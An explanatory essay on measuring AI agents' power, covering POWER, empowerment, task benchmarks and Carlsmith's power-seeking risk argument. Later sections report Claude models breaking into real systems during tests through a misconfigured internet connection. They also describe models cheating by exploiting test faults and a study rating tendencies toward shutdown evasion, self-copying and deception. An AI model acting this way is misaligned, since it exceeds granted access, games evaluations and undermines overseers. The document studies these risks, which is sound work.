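Allowing only policies that the hardware in a given state can run does surprisingly little to repair POWER. If the best of twenty places for some goal is the seventeenth, the best policy is "go to place 17", which almost any computer can run. The hard part is working out that the answer is 17, and POWER leaves out that work because the policy is chosen separately for each goal.

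Hardware limits matter once a single program has to read the goal and work out what to do. This is the idea behind *bounded optimality*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined in 1995. As Orseau and Ring describe it, the program runs for a fixed time at each step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and a default action occurs if it hasn't produced an answer. Each program's value is first averaged across a set of environments, and the best program is the one with the highest average.

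With twenty options, a program that compares two of them scores 0.667. If the hardware has time to compare nine, the best program for it scores 0.9. POWER is 20/21, or about 0.952. Better software could add 0.233 on the present hardware, and unlimited hardware could add another 0.052.

### Orseau and Ring's measure without a boundary

Orseau and Ring remove the separation in stages. They first combine universal intelligence with bounded optimality, so that at each step the agent outputs an action and the code it will use next, within limits on time and memory. In the second stage, *space embedding*, the agent only proposes its next code, which the environment can keep, change or erase. But an outside device still does the agent's computing.

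In the final stage, *space-time embedding*, the environment does the computing as well. The agent is then just some bits in the world, which change according to the same laws as all the other bits. If x₁ stands for its initial bits and x₂, x₃ and so on for what they later become, its value is

V(x₁) = E[Σ wₜ × u(x₁, …, xₜ)],

where u says how good the history is so far, wₜ is the weight of step t, and the average E is over the ways the world might develop. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value, among those up to some maximum length. There is no separate limit on computing time, because the world determines how much computing gets done.

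Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The designer fills in a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, the agent's "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. A good initial square might detect and dodge gliders, and the heart might drift away from where it started. Orseau and Ring note that the line between agent and environment can soon blur or disappear. The only real choice is the designer's choice of how to fill in the square, and the designer is also part of the world.

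In the terms used here, V(x₁) is the achieved value of one program in one place for one goal. Averaging it over goals gives a joint score, but the average can be uninformative. The utility function is applied to the history from outside, and the program need not contain any trace of it. A program is goal-blind if its bits are the same for every goal and nothing in the world reveals the goal. When every history has the same average utility across goals, all initial strings tie, for the same reason that goal-blind policies tied earlier. To avoid the tie, someone has to write the goal into the initial bits or arrange for the program to learn it. Writing the goal into the bits brings back the goal-to-policy rule, which the programmer now applies.

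Wyeth and Hutter think this measure captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. That seems right for anyone hoping to compute a score, because the formula needs a model of the whole world, and Orseau and Ring admit that we greatly lack insight into what that model should be. But the measure shows that a joint score can be defined without the boundary between agent and situation that separate scores require.

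Later work has mostly changed what the agent believes about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, as parts of a single universe. An earlier variant of AIXI, built on a device called a reflective oracle, can reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter favour that approach but consider the agent's still unlimited computing power a serious limitation. A theory that assumes unlimited computing power can't be used to work out how much a chip is worth to an agent.

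### Dividing by the resources used

Another way to isolate the agent's contribution is to adjust for what it had to work with. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. His previous post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, explains how to calculate optimization power by counting the outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved, and comparing that number with the number of possible outcomes. If there are 4 such outcomes out of 1,024, the agent has hit a target 1/256 the size of the whole space. This is 8 bits of optimization, because halving the space eight times leaves 1/256 of it.

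The proposal rightly accounts for the computing an agent uses, which universal intelligence leaves out. An agent that gets the same result with half the computing has a better method, but one that gets a better result only because it was given more computing may not. In the chip example, dividing by computing used would stop the program from getting full credit for its purchase.

However, the ranking depends on how one does the division. Suppose an agent with nine options uses one unit of a resource for each option it examines and then takes the best of those.

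| | Examines 1 | Examines 2 | Examines 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
| Score per unit | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Gain over a blind choice, per unit | 0 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| The same, with a fixed cost of 10 units | 0 | 0.014 | 0.021 |

Dividing the plain score by the cost ranks the agent that examines one option first, even though it chooses at random. Using the gain over a random choice instead ranks the agent that examines two options first. If building each agent also cost 10 units, the agent that examines all nine would rank first. Measuring the score in bits doesn't solve this, because a random pick from 1,024 outcomes achieves about 1.4 bits on average at almost no cost, so its ratio can be enormous.

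It is also unclear what should count as a resource. Time, electricity, money and training data have no natural exchange rate, and dividing by earlier optimization could rank agents completely differently. A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, argued that something is a resource only if using it has an opportunity cost, which depends on the agent's ultimate goal. The list of resources would then change from one goal to the next, which is awkward for an average over goals. If a goal rewards having money at the end, every dollar spent already lowers the result, so dividing by dollars would penalise the agent twice.

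Reporting the score at several budgets is safer than dividing it by the resources used. If one program scores 0.8 with a budget of ten units and another scores 0.7, the first is better at that budget, wherever zero lies on the reward scale. The order may reverse at a hundred units, and a single ratio would not show this. Someone still has to choose which resources to limit, but readers can see that choice.

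### When the situation includes other agents

The value of a state also depends on what other people and programs will do in it. A POWER calculation for one agent has to treat everyone else as part of the transitions, so it needs their policies as an input.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) makes this input explicit. In its games, each player receives a random goal, and then all the players act once, at the same time. A *strategy profile* states how every player would act for each goal they might have. A player's POWER is the expected reward of their best action when the other players follow the profile, averaged over the player's possible goals. Turner first considered defining power as what someone could achieve if everyone else did their best to stop them. The final definition covers that case and others, such as teammates who do whatever one asks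 and teammates who sabotage one's work.

Their main result concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof uses the fact that a player's best possible result is at least as high as their actual result. The actual results add up to c, so any POWER above c is the total the players lose through their own mistakes.

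For example, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if their choices match, and Ben wins 1 if they don't. Each has only one goal, so there is nothing to average over.

| | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann chooses heads 70% of the time, Ben 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Both choose heads 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, Ann is already winning, and Ben could win by switching to tails. They can't both win, so the pair could never collect the sum of 2. In the second row, Ann's bias doesn't affect her own POWER, which depends only on Ben's play. When she corrects it, Ben's POWER falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and hers stays at 0.5. Ben's loss brings Ann no gain, although Stavrianos and Turner suggest that in games with several players, one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss.

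Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays, and suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would make the quantity look constant when it isn't, and that our intuitions about power may be wrong here. The joint score avoids this objection because it measures what players actually achieve, which in a constant-sum game always adds up to c, however badly they play.

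The result doesn't hold in all games, because when everyone has the same rewards, a change that helps one player can help them all. Most real situations fall between these games and the ones the result covers, and the original post proves nothing about those intermediate cases.

Holding everyone else's policy fixed can also be unrealistic. Meulemans and colleagues discuss two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 for defecting while the other cooperates. If we hold the other program at "cooperate", the best reward is 5. But the programs are identical and will make the same choice, so the only possible rewards are 3 and 1. Reputation causes a similar problem. Turner mentions the game of chicken, in which one driver can make the other swerve by convincing them that he will tear off his own steering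 wheel. Turner and Stavrianos leave this kind of power out of their definition.

### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two simulated agents in a maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They sampled the two agents' goals independently. For each of its goals, the human agent first learned a policy while the AI agent moved at random. They then froze that policy and trained the AI agent to respond to it as well as possible. The human agent could not adapt in turn, which represents an AI that learns much faster than people do.

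The maze has 31 cells, so the two agents can occupy 961 pairs of positions. Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER for each pair. States that were better for the AI agent tended to be worse for the human agent. In one comparison at γ = 0.1, the human agent was in the same cell both times, but its POWER was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction, where it had more ways to go. The AI agent's own POWER hardly depended on where the human agent was.

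Harris and Suo then stopped letting the agents occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states.

| | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when next to each other and so did better by keeping apart. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents, because the AI agent had its highest POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead end, and the human agent's POWER was much lower there. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

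The negative correlations in the first column come from the goal distribution, not from blocking, since those agents could walk through each other. Harris and Suo gave every pair of positions its own independent reward, so each agent cared where the other one was. If each agent's goals had depended only on its own position, the AI agent's location would have made no difference to the human agent, and the correlation would have been exactly zero. The blocking results don't depend on the goal distribution in the same way, because a trapped agent loses options even if it cares only about its own position.

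The two agents' scores also measure different things. The AI agent's POWER is a situation score, because it uses the best response to the human agent's policies. The human agent's POWER is a joint score, because it uses policies that the agent learned when the AI agent moved at random. A low score for the human agent could therefore mean that its position was bad or that its policies were out of date. Retraining it against the AI agent's final policies would distinguish these causes, since any improvement would come from updating its policies. But the AI agent would then have reason to change its own policies, and if both kept adapting, they might settle into any of several equilibria, each with a different POWER for the same state.

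## What tests of present AI systems measure

Harris and Suo could calculate POWER because a computer can solve a small maze for any goal, but nobody can do that for a language model with a web browser. Testers instead run present AI systems on a set of tasks and count the successes. The results are achieved values, because the testers don't calculate the best policy. The testers also choose the system's tools and starting point, so most results are joint scores.

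To classify a result, one can ask:

- What did the testers hold fixed, including the model, its tools, its permissions and its time?
- Which goals did they sample, and how did they weight them?
- Do they know the best possible result?

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 programming tasks. If faulty checks reject every solution to 20 of the tasks, nobody could pass more than 80, so the model passed three quarters of the tasks that could be passed. If it passes 70 once the testers let it search the web, the 10 extra passes depend on the search tool as well as the model. On 100 tasks from another field, it might pass only 30.

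### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files the job requires, and the work that a human professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare its work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds, so every project has the same weight.

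In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which would be 99 projects, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a score near 41% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain a lead of one or two points but not a lead of 20.

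Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, a setting that lets the model use more computation. The 41.3% result therefore reflects the model, that setting and its tools together. If the 2025 agents did not have equivalent tools and limits, some of the rise since then may come from those differences rather than from better models.

The goals come from the briefs. The network in Filan's example, trained on one Atari game, had no obvious place to put a new goal, but a tester can put one in a language model's instructions. The model doesn't have to discover the goal from rewards, as Legg and Hutter's agents do. The sample of goals is still narrow, because every project ends in files that one person can send to another, which excludes work such as running a company or repairing a roof.

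Scoring each project as a success or a failure can also make a small improvement in the work produce a large rise in the score. An agent whose work was always slightly worse than the professional's would score 0%, and making it slightly better could raise the score to 100%.

The best possible result is unusually easy to work out, because an agent that can write any file has a possible policy of writing the professional's own file, byte by byte. POWER includes this policy even though no agent would come up with it. The situation score is therefore 100%, provided that the limits on time and output leave room for the file. It was also 100% in October 2025, when the best agent's success rate was 2.5%. Success rates rose sixteenfold while the situation score didn't change, so the index can't be measuring power in Turner and colleagues' sense. It measures average achievement on these projects with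 a fixed set of tools.

The same model can look less capable on a different sample of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This result doesn't contradict the 41.3%, because both the tasks and the standard were different.

### METR's task-length measure

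A success rate depends on how many hard tasks the testers happened to include. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid this by reporting the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to 50%, with length measured as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed.
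2. Run the AI agent six times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's *time horizon*.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If a test has equal numbers of the two, the agent's success rate is 50%. If three quarters of the tasks are one-hour tasks, the rate is 65%, although the horizon is still four hours.

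The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

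When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the measure, the horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was around 50 minutes, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, because going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at that rate, and the two publications are 20 months apart.

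The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because difficult tasks were scarce. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection that January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were long.

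Estimates of how long tasks take people are a further source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that many people gave up on looks quicker than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

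The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

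A time horizon describes what one agent achieves, although it is a point on a curve rather than an average over goals. METR chooses the software that runs each model, gives the model tools, and limits its time and the amount of text it can produce, so the horizon describes the model in this whole setup. The best possible result is known for tasks that a person has finished. For many of the longest tasks, METR has only an estimate of the human time, which is weaker evidence that anyone could do them under the test's conditions.

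A model's score can also depend on which policies the test allows. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as exploiting faults in the test. Counting those runs as failures measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting them as successes measures how well it earns the reward that the computer actually gives. An optimal value calculated from that same reward would include cheating too, so anyone comparing the model's score with the optimal value has to apply the same rule to both.

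The older tasks all had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks like those used to measure it, and may be far too high for research that depends on choosing a good question.

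### Empowerment as a rating of agents

Writing hundreds of tasks takes a lot of work, and an agent may be good at things that nobody thought to test. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes a measure that needs no list of goals. Empowerment, discussed earlier as a rival to POWER, depends on how many states an agent can reach when chance plays no part. Song and colleagues instead calculate *effective empowerment*, which is how much an agent's present action reveals about its later state. They use the actions the agent actually takes and average over the states it visits.

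Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, each leading to a different place where it stays for good. Each goal gives the two places rewards drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The agent knows its goal, and we watch which button it presses over many goals.

| How the agent chooses | Effective empowerment | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| The better place for each goal | 1 bit | 0.667 |
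| At random | 1 bit | 0.500 |
| The worse place for each goal | 1 bit | 0.333 |
| Always the same place | 0 bits | 0.500 |

The first three agents press each button half the time, and the button always determines where they end up, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. An observer learns nothing new from the last agent's action. POWER is 0.667 in every row. The *channel capacity*, which is the highest empowerment that any policy could have from that position, is also the same for all four agents, at 1 bit.

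Channel capacity thus scores only the position. Effective empowerment scores a particular agent in that position, as a joint score does, but it doesn't measure whether the agent achieves its goals. Song and colleagues expect it to track average reward across many goals, and test whether it does.

Song and colleagues tested agents in simple games, including a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Agents that could write out their reasoning before acting had an effective empowerment of 0.29 bits, compared with 0.09 bits for agents that couldn't, and they also earned more reward. When the researchers added disks, effective empowerment fell further below the channel capacity. This gap is analogous to the shortfall between a joint score and POWER.

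On three of the realistic websites tested, four models' empowerment correlated closely with their rewards (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but on an online shop it did not. The agents could navigate the shop easily, and Song and colleagues suggest that they had trouble reasoning about prices. On another site, the model Qwen had high empowerment but did badly because it left the site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. In a test of customer service for a retailer, where every model failed nearly all of the tasks, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They made up invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, which the measure counted as control.

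The measure may be more useful for noticing important moments. Song and colleagues set up a site where the agent had to find a password and log in before it could do its work. One version of GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and entering invalid details scored −0.094. (True values can't be negative, but estimates can be.) Logging in doesn't change the agent's abilities, but it opens much more of the site to it. A monitor could look for such jumps in the score without a list of dangerous actions.

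### The same model with internet access

A more serious change of situation happened by accident. Anthropic's September 2026 post *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were supposed to find secret information on a machine set up for the exercise. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models in seven runs.

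The misconfiguration added outcomes that the exercise was supposed to exclude, but it didn't change the models. A score for the exercise as designed would therefore have described a different situation. For any goal distribution that gives some value to those outcomes, POWER would have been higher than the designers thought, whichever model they were testing. Anyone relying on the written instructions would have been wrong about which permissions the testers had held fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the first three incidents with one in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given a model internet access on purpose.

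Even Anthropic had to search its records to find out what had happened. Its first report, in July, identified three of the incidents after a review of 141,006 runs. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If those six runs had scored 0 for safe conduct and every other run 1, the average would have been 0.99996, which is why the average is the wrong figure to use for rare and serious outcomes.

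The models also had false information, and an agent's policy depends on what it has observed. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to think the real targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong, because it rested on what the models had said about their own beliefs. To investigate further, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that it had no permission. Claude Mythos 5 carried on until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

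These experiments hold the model fixed and vary the situation. Anthropic also compared several models in one simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The rates also don't show which model is the most capable attacker, because a model may be able to do what it refuses to do.

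### What a model tends to do

A model's *tendency* is how often it chooses a certain kind of action. This is neither an agent score nor a situation score. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) measured one tendency at 16 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model. They were studying instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources or survival, help with most final goals. If reinforcement learning makes models better at pursuing goals, it might also make them more inclined to seek those means.

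OLMo-3 learned first to imitate example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse ones, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. At each stage, Alparslan and colleagues gave the model the same 76 tasks, covering six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, making copies of itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it expressed that sort of reasoning. Replies rated 0.5 or higher counted towards the *instrumental rate*.

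| Point in training | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first and last rows, the model stopped giving such replies on 13 tasks and started giving them on 3. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues also ran a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and its rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

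The peak is less certain than the decline. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's replies but on only 55% at step 200, where chance agreement would be 50%. The replies also had a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the model wrote longer reasoning later in training, the limit may have cut off more of its answers and lowered the rate, so it would be worth repeating the test with a higher limit.

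Even a perfectly measured instrumental rate would not show what the model could achieve. A reply with a hopeless plan for avoiding shutdown counts the same as one with a plan that would work, and the model has no tools to try either. The same training could make a model better at avoiding shutdown but less likely to propose it. To measure how well a model can avoid shutdown, testers would have to put it in a closed environment, instruct it to stay running, let it act, and record how often it succeeded.

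## Which score each step of an AI risk argument needs

An argument about AI risk has to cover how well a model can avoid shutdown, whether it would try, and what would happen to people if it succeeded. Even a perfect measurement of the first would not answer the other two, so the argument needs several different quantities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a detailed version of the argument in six premises about the years up to 2070.

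1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
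4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about a 5% chance of catastrophe. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

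Carlsmith supports the premises about power-seeking with the further claim that power is useful for most goals. The table includes this claim and gives the quantity that each step needs.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Capable systems will exist | An agent score on tasks that bring power |
| Developers will have strong reasons to build them | The costs and benefits to developers |
| Power helps with most goals | A comparison of situation scores |
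| Some systems will seek power | Their motives, and their own estimates of what they could achieve |
| They will succeed | A joint score, with human opposition as part of the situation |
| Humanity will lose control | The fall in people's own joint score |
| This would be a catastrophe | A judgement about what is valuable |

### Capable systems and useful power

The first premise needs an agent score, because Carlsmith doesn't assume that a system has any particular opportunities to act. Even a system that can only answer questions could qualify. But universal intelligence is the wrong agent score here, because the weights in the score this premise needs come from the situation. Carlsmith chose tasks such as hacking, persuasion and scientific research because they bring power in today's world, and he expects the list to change as society and technology do.

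An average could also miss the systems he is worried about. Suppose the best human scores 90 on each of five such tasks. One system scores 99 at hacking and 20 on each of the other four, for an average of about 36. Another scores 50 on all five. The second system has the higher average, but only the first outperforms the best human at any task.

The other two properties in the premise aren't scores. AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the Go board, so its plans can't account for how power over people could help it. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it wrote the plan to advance an objective of its own.

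The claim that power helps with most goals is about situations. Carlsmith describes power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, and he refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a formal definition, POWER. The two definitions don't quite match, because POWER assumes an optimal agent and so leaves out the benefit of a chip that only helps a program think. POWER is also an average, so a move that increases it can be best for only a minority of goals, as in the hilltop example. To show that power would help the systems people build, one would have to compare their joint scores with and without it.

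### Will the system try, and would it succeed?

An AI system can have a bad goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. This does harm, but the system isn't trying to gain anything. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to work out how to keep that one town supplied, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

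Carlsmith's hypothesis is that if an advanced system plans in pursuit of a problematic goal in some circumstances, we should expect by default that it would also seek power in some circumstances. These can be any circumstances that physics allows, whereas the fourth premise is about the ones that deployed systems will actually meet. A system that would seek power only if someone handed it control of every data centre fits the hypothesis but doesn't support the premise.

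In the second essay of a later series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith admits that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now asks whether seeking power would be rational for a particular system, given everything it cares about and all its options. The system must be able to plan, must care about outcomes in the world, and must care about them over a long enough period. If it has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, it may not have time to hack into more computers, however useful they would be. It then compares its best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend, with its best alternative. The comparison depends on:

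- how much it likes the alternative
- how much it wants what it would gain by succeeding
- how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way
- how bad failure would be
- how likely it thinks success is.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company and go on the run. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, she values her present life at 0.5, the money and life abroad at 0.8, and failure at 0.1. Having to lie and steal takes 0.1 off the value of success. If she thinks her chance of success is p, trying is worth

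p × (0.8 − 0.1) + (1 − p) × 0.1.

At p = 50% this comes to 0.40, so she stays in her job. She would try only if she thought her chance was above two thirds. If she hated her job and valued her present life at 0.3, she would try at 50%.

Suppose she believes her chance of success is 80% when it is still 50%. Trying then seems to her to be worth 0.58, so she goes ahead. We need her estimate to predict whether she will try, and the real chance to predict whether she will succeed. The same applies to an AI system, whose real chance depends on its abilities, its access and what people do to stop it.

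The two predictions can't be made separately either. Carlsmith's premises are conditional, so the fifth is only about the systems that do seek power, and these may be unusual. They will succeed less often than a typical system would if most of them try because they are overconfident, and more often if most of them have a good plan.

### Does humanity lose what the system gains?

An AI system could gain power without anyone else losing any. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the others would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any outcome. With eight possible pizzas and independent uniform rewards, each friend has a POWER of 8/9.

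Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. This is plausible, and the multi-agent version of POWER supports it for some games. But it means that to predict human disempowerment, we need to measure, or at least estimate, what people could achieve before and after, not just score the AI system.

POWER is the wrong score for the human side. Suppose an AI system runs the world's infrastructure and will hand it back to anyone who types a 40-digit code that nobody knows. Humanity's POWER is still high, because the best policy for almost any goal begins by typing the code, but humanity's joint score has fallen sharply. An average over people could also mislead, since it might rise if a few people gained a great deal while most lost control of their lives. Carlsmith's premise is about a permanent loss for nearly everyone.

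### From useful to pursued

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. Some things, he wrote, would increase an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad quotes this statement and separates three claims:

- **Goal realization.** Some things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
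- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument from power-seeking needs catastrophic goal pursuit, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for goal realization. He has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. And most people who seek money don't want to rule the world.

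Usefulness and pursuit can differ widely, even for an optimal agent. Suppose an agent has two options, and money would add seven more. All nine have independent, uniformly distributed rewards, and getting the money subtracts a fixed amount from the final reward.

| Cost of getting the money | Share of goals for which it is worth getting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 34% |
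| 0.5 | 15% |

The money raises the situation score from 0.667 to 0.9, a gain of 0.233. An agent that had to decide before learning its goal would therefore accept a loss of 0.2 to get the money, but most agents that already knew their goals would not.

Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks is a slightly different case, because a goal here is a complete reward function. If the states record how an agent got its money, its dislike of robbery is already part of its goal, and an optimal agent will rob a bank if it would gain overall after counting that dislike. Such agents pursue whatever best serves their complete goal, so the disagreement is about which complete goals AI systems will have. With independent uniform rewards, a state in which the agent has robbed a bank is as likely to have a high reward as any other, so robbery has no typical penalty. Nobody thinks human goals are like that, and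 whether AI goals will be depends on training. Averaging over a goal distribution can't settle this, because someone has to choose the distribution first.

Thorstad makes a similar point about the theorem of Turner and colleagues, which counts the ways of reshuffling rewards among states. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values helping far above the rest. Of the 24 ways to reshuffle those four values among the actions, 18 give a crime the highest value. It doesn't follow that this person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would raise the proportion without making the person any more dangerous.

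The theorem also seems to support the wrong step. It suggests that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that a system would try to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that this needs further argument, and cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

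Defenders can concede most of this and still have a case. Tarsney's version of the argument assumes that if most goals favour seeking power, developers will find it hard to be very confident, before deploying a new system, that they have trained the tendency out. It doesn't assume that developers will pick goals at random. Tarsney writes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". On this view, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that training has worked. Thorstad himself describes cases where training went wrong. In one, an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful cut them all down when its surroundings changed.

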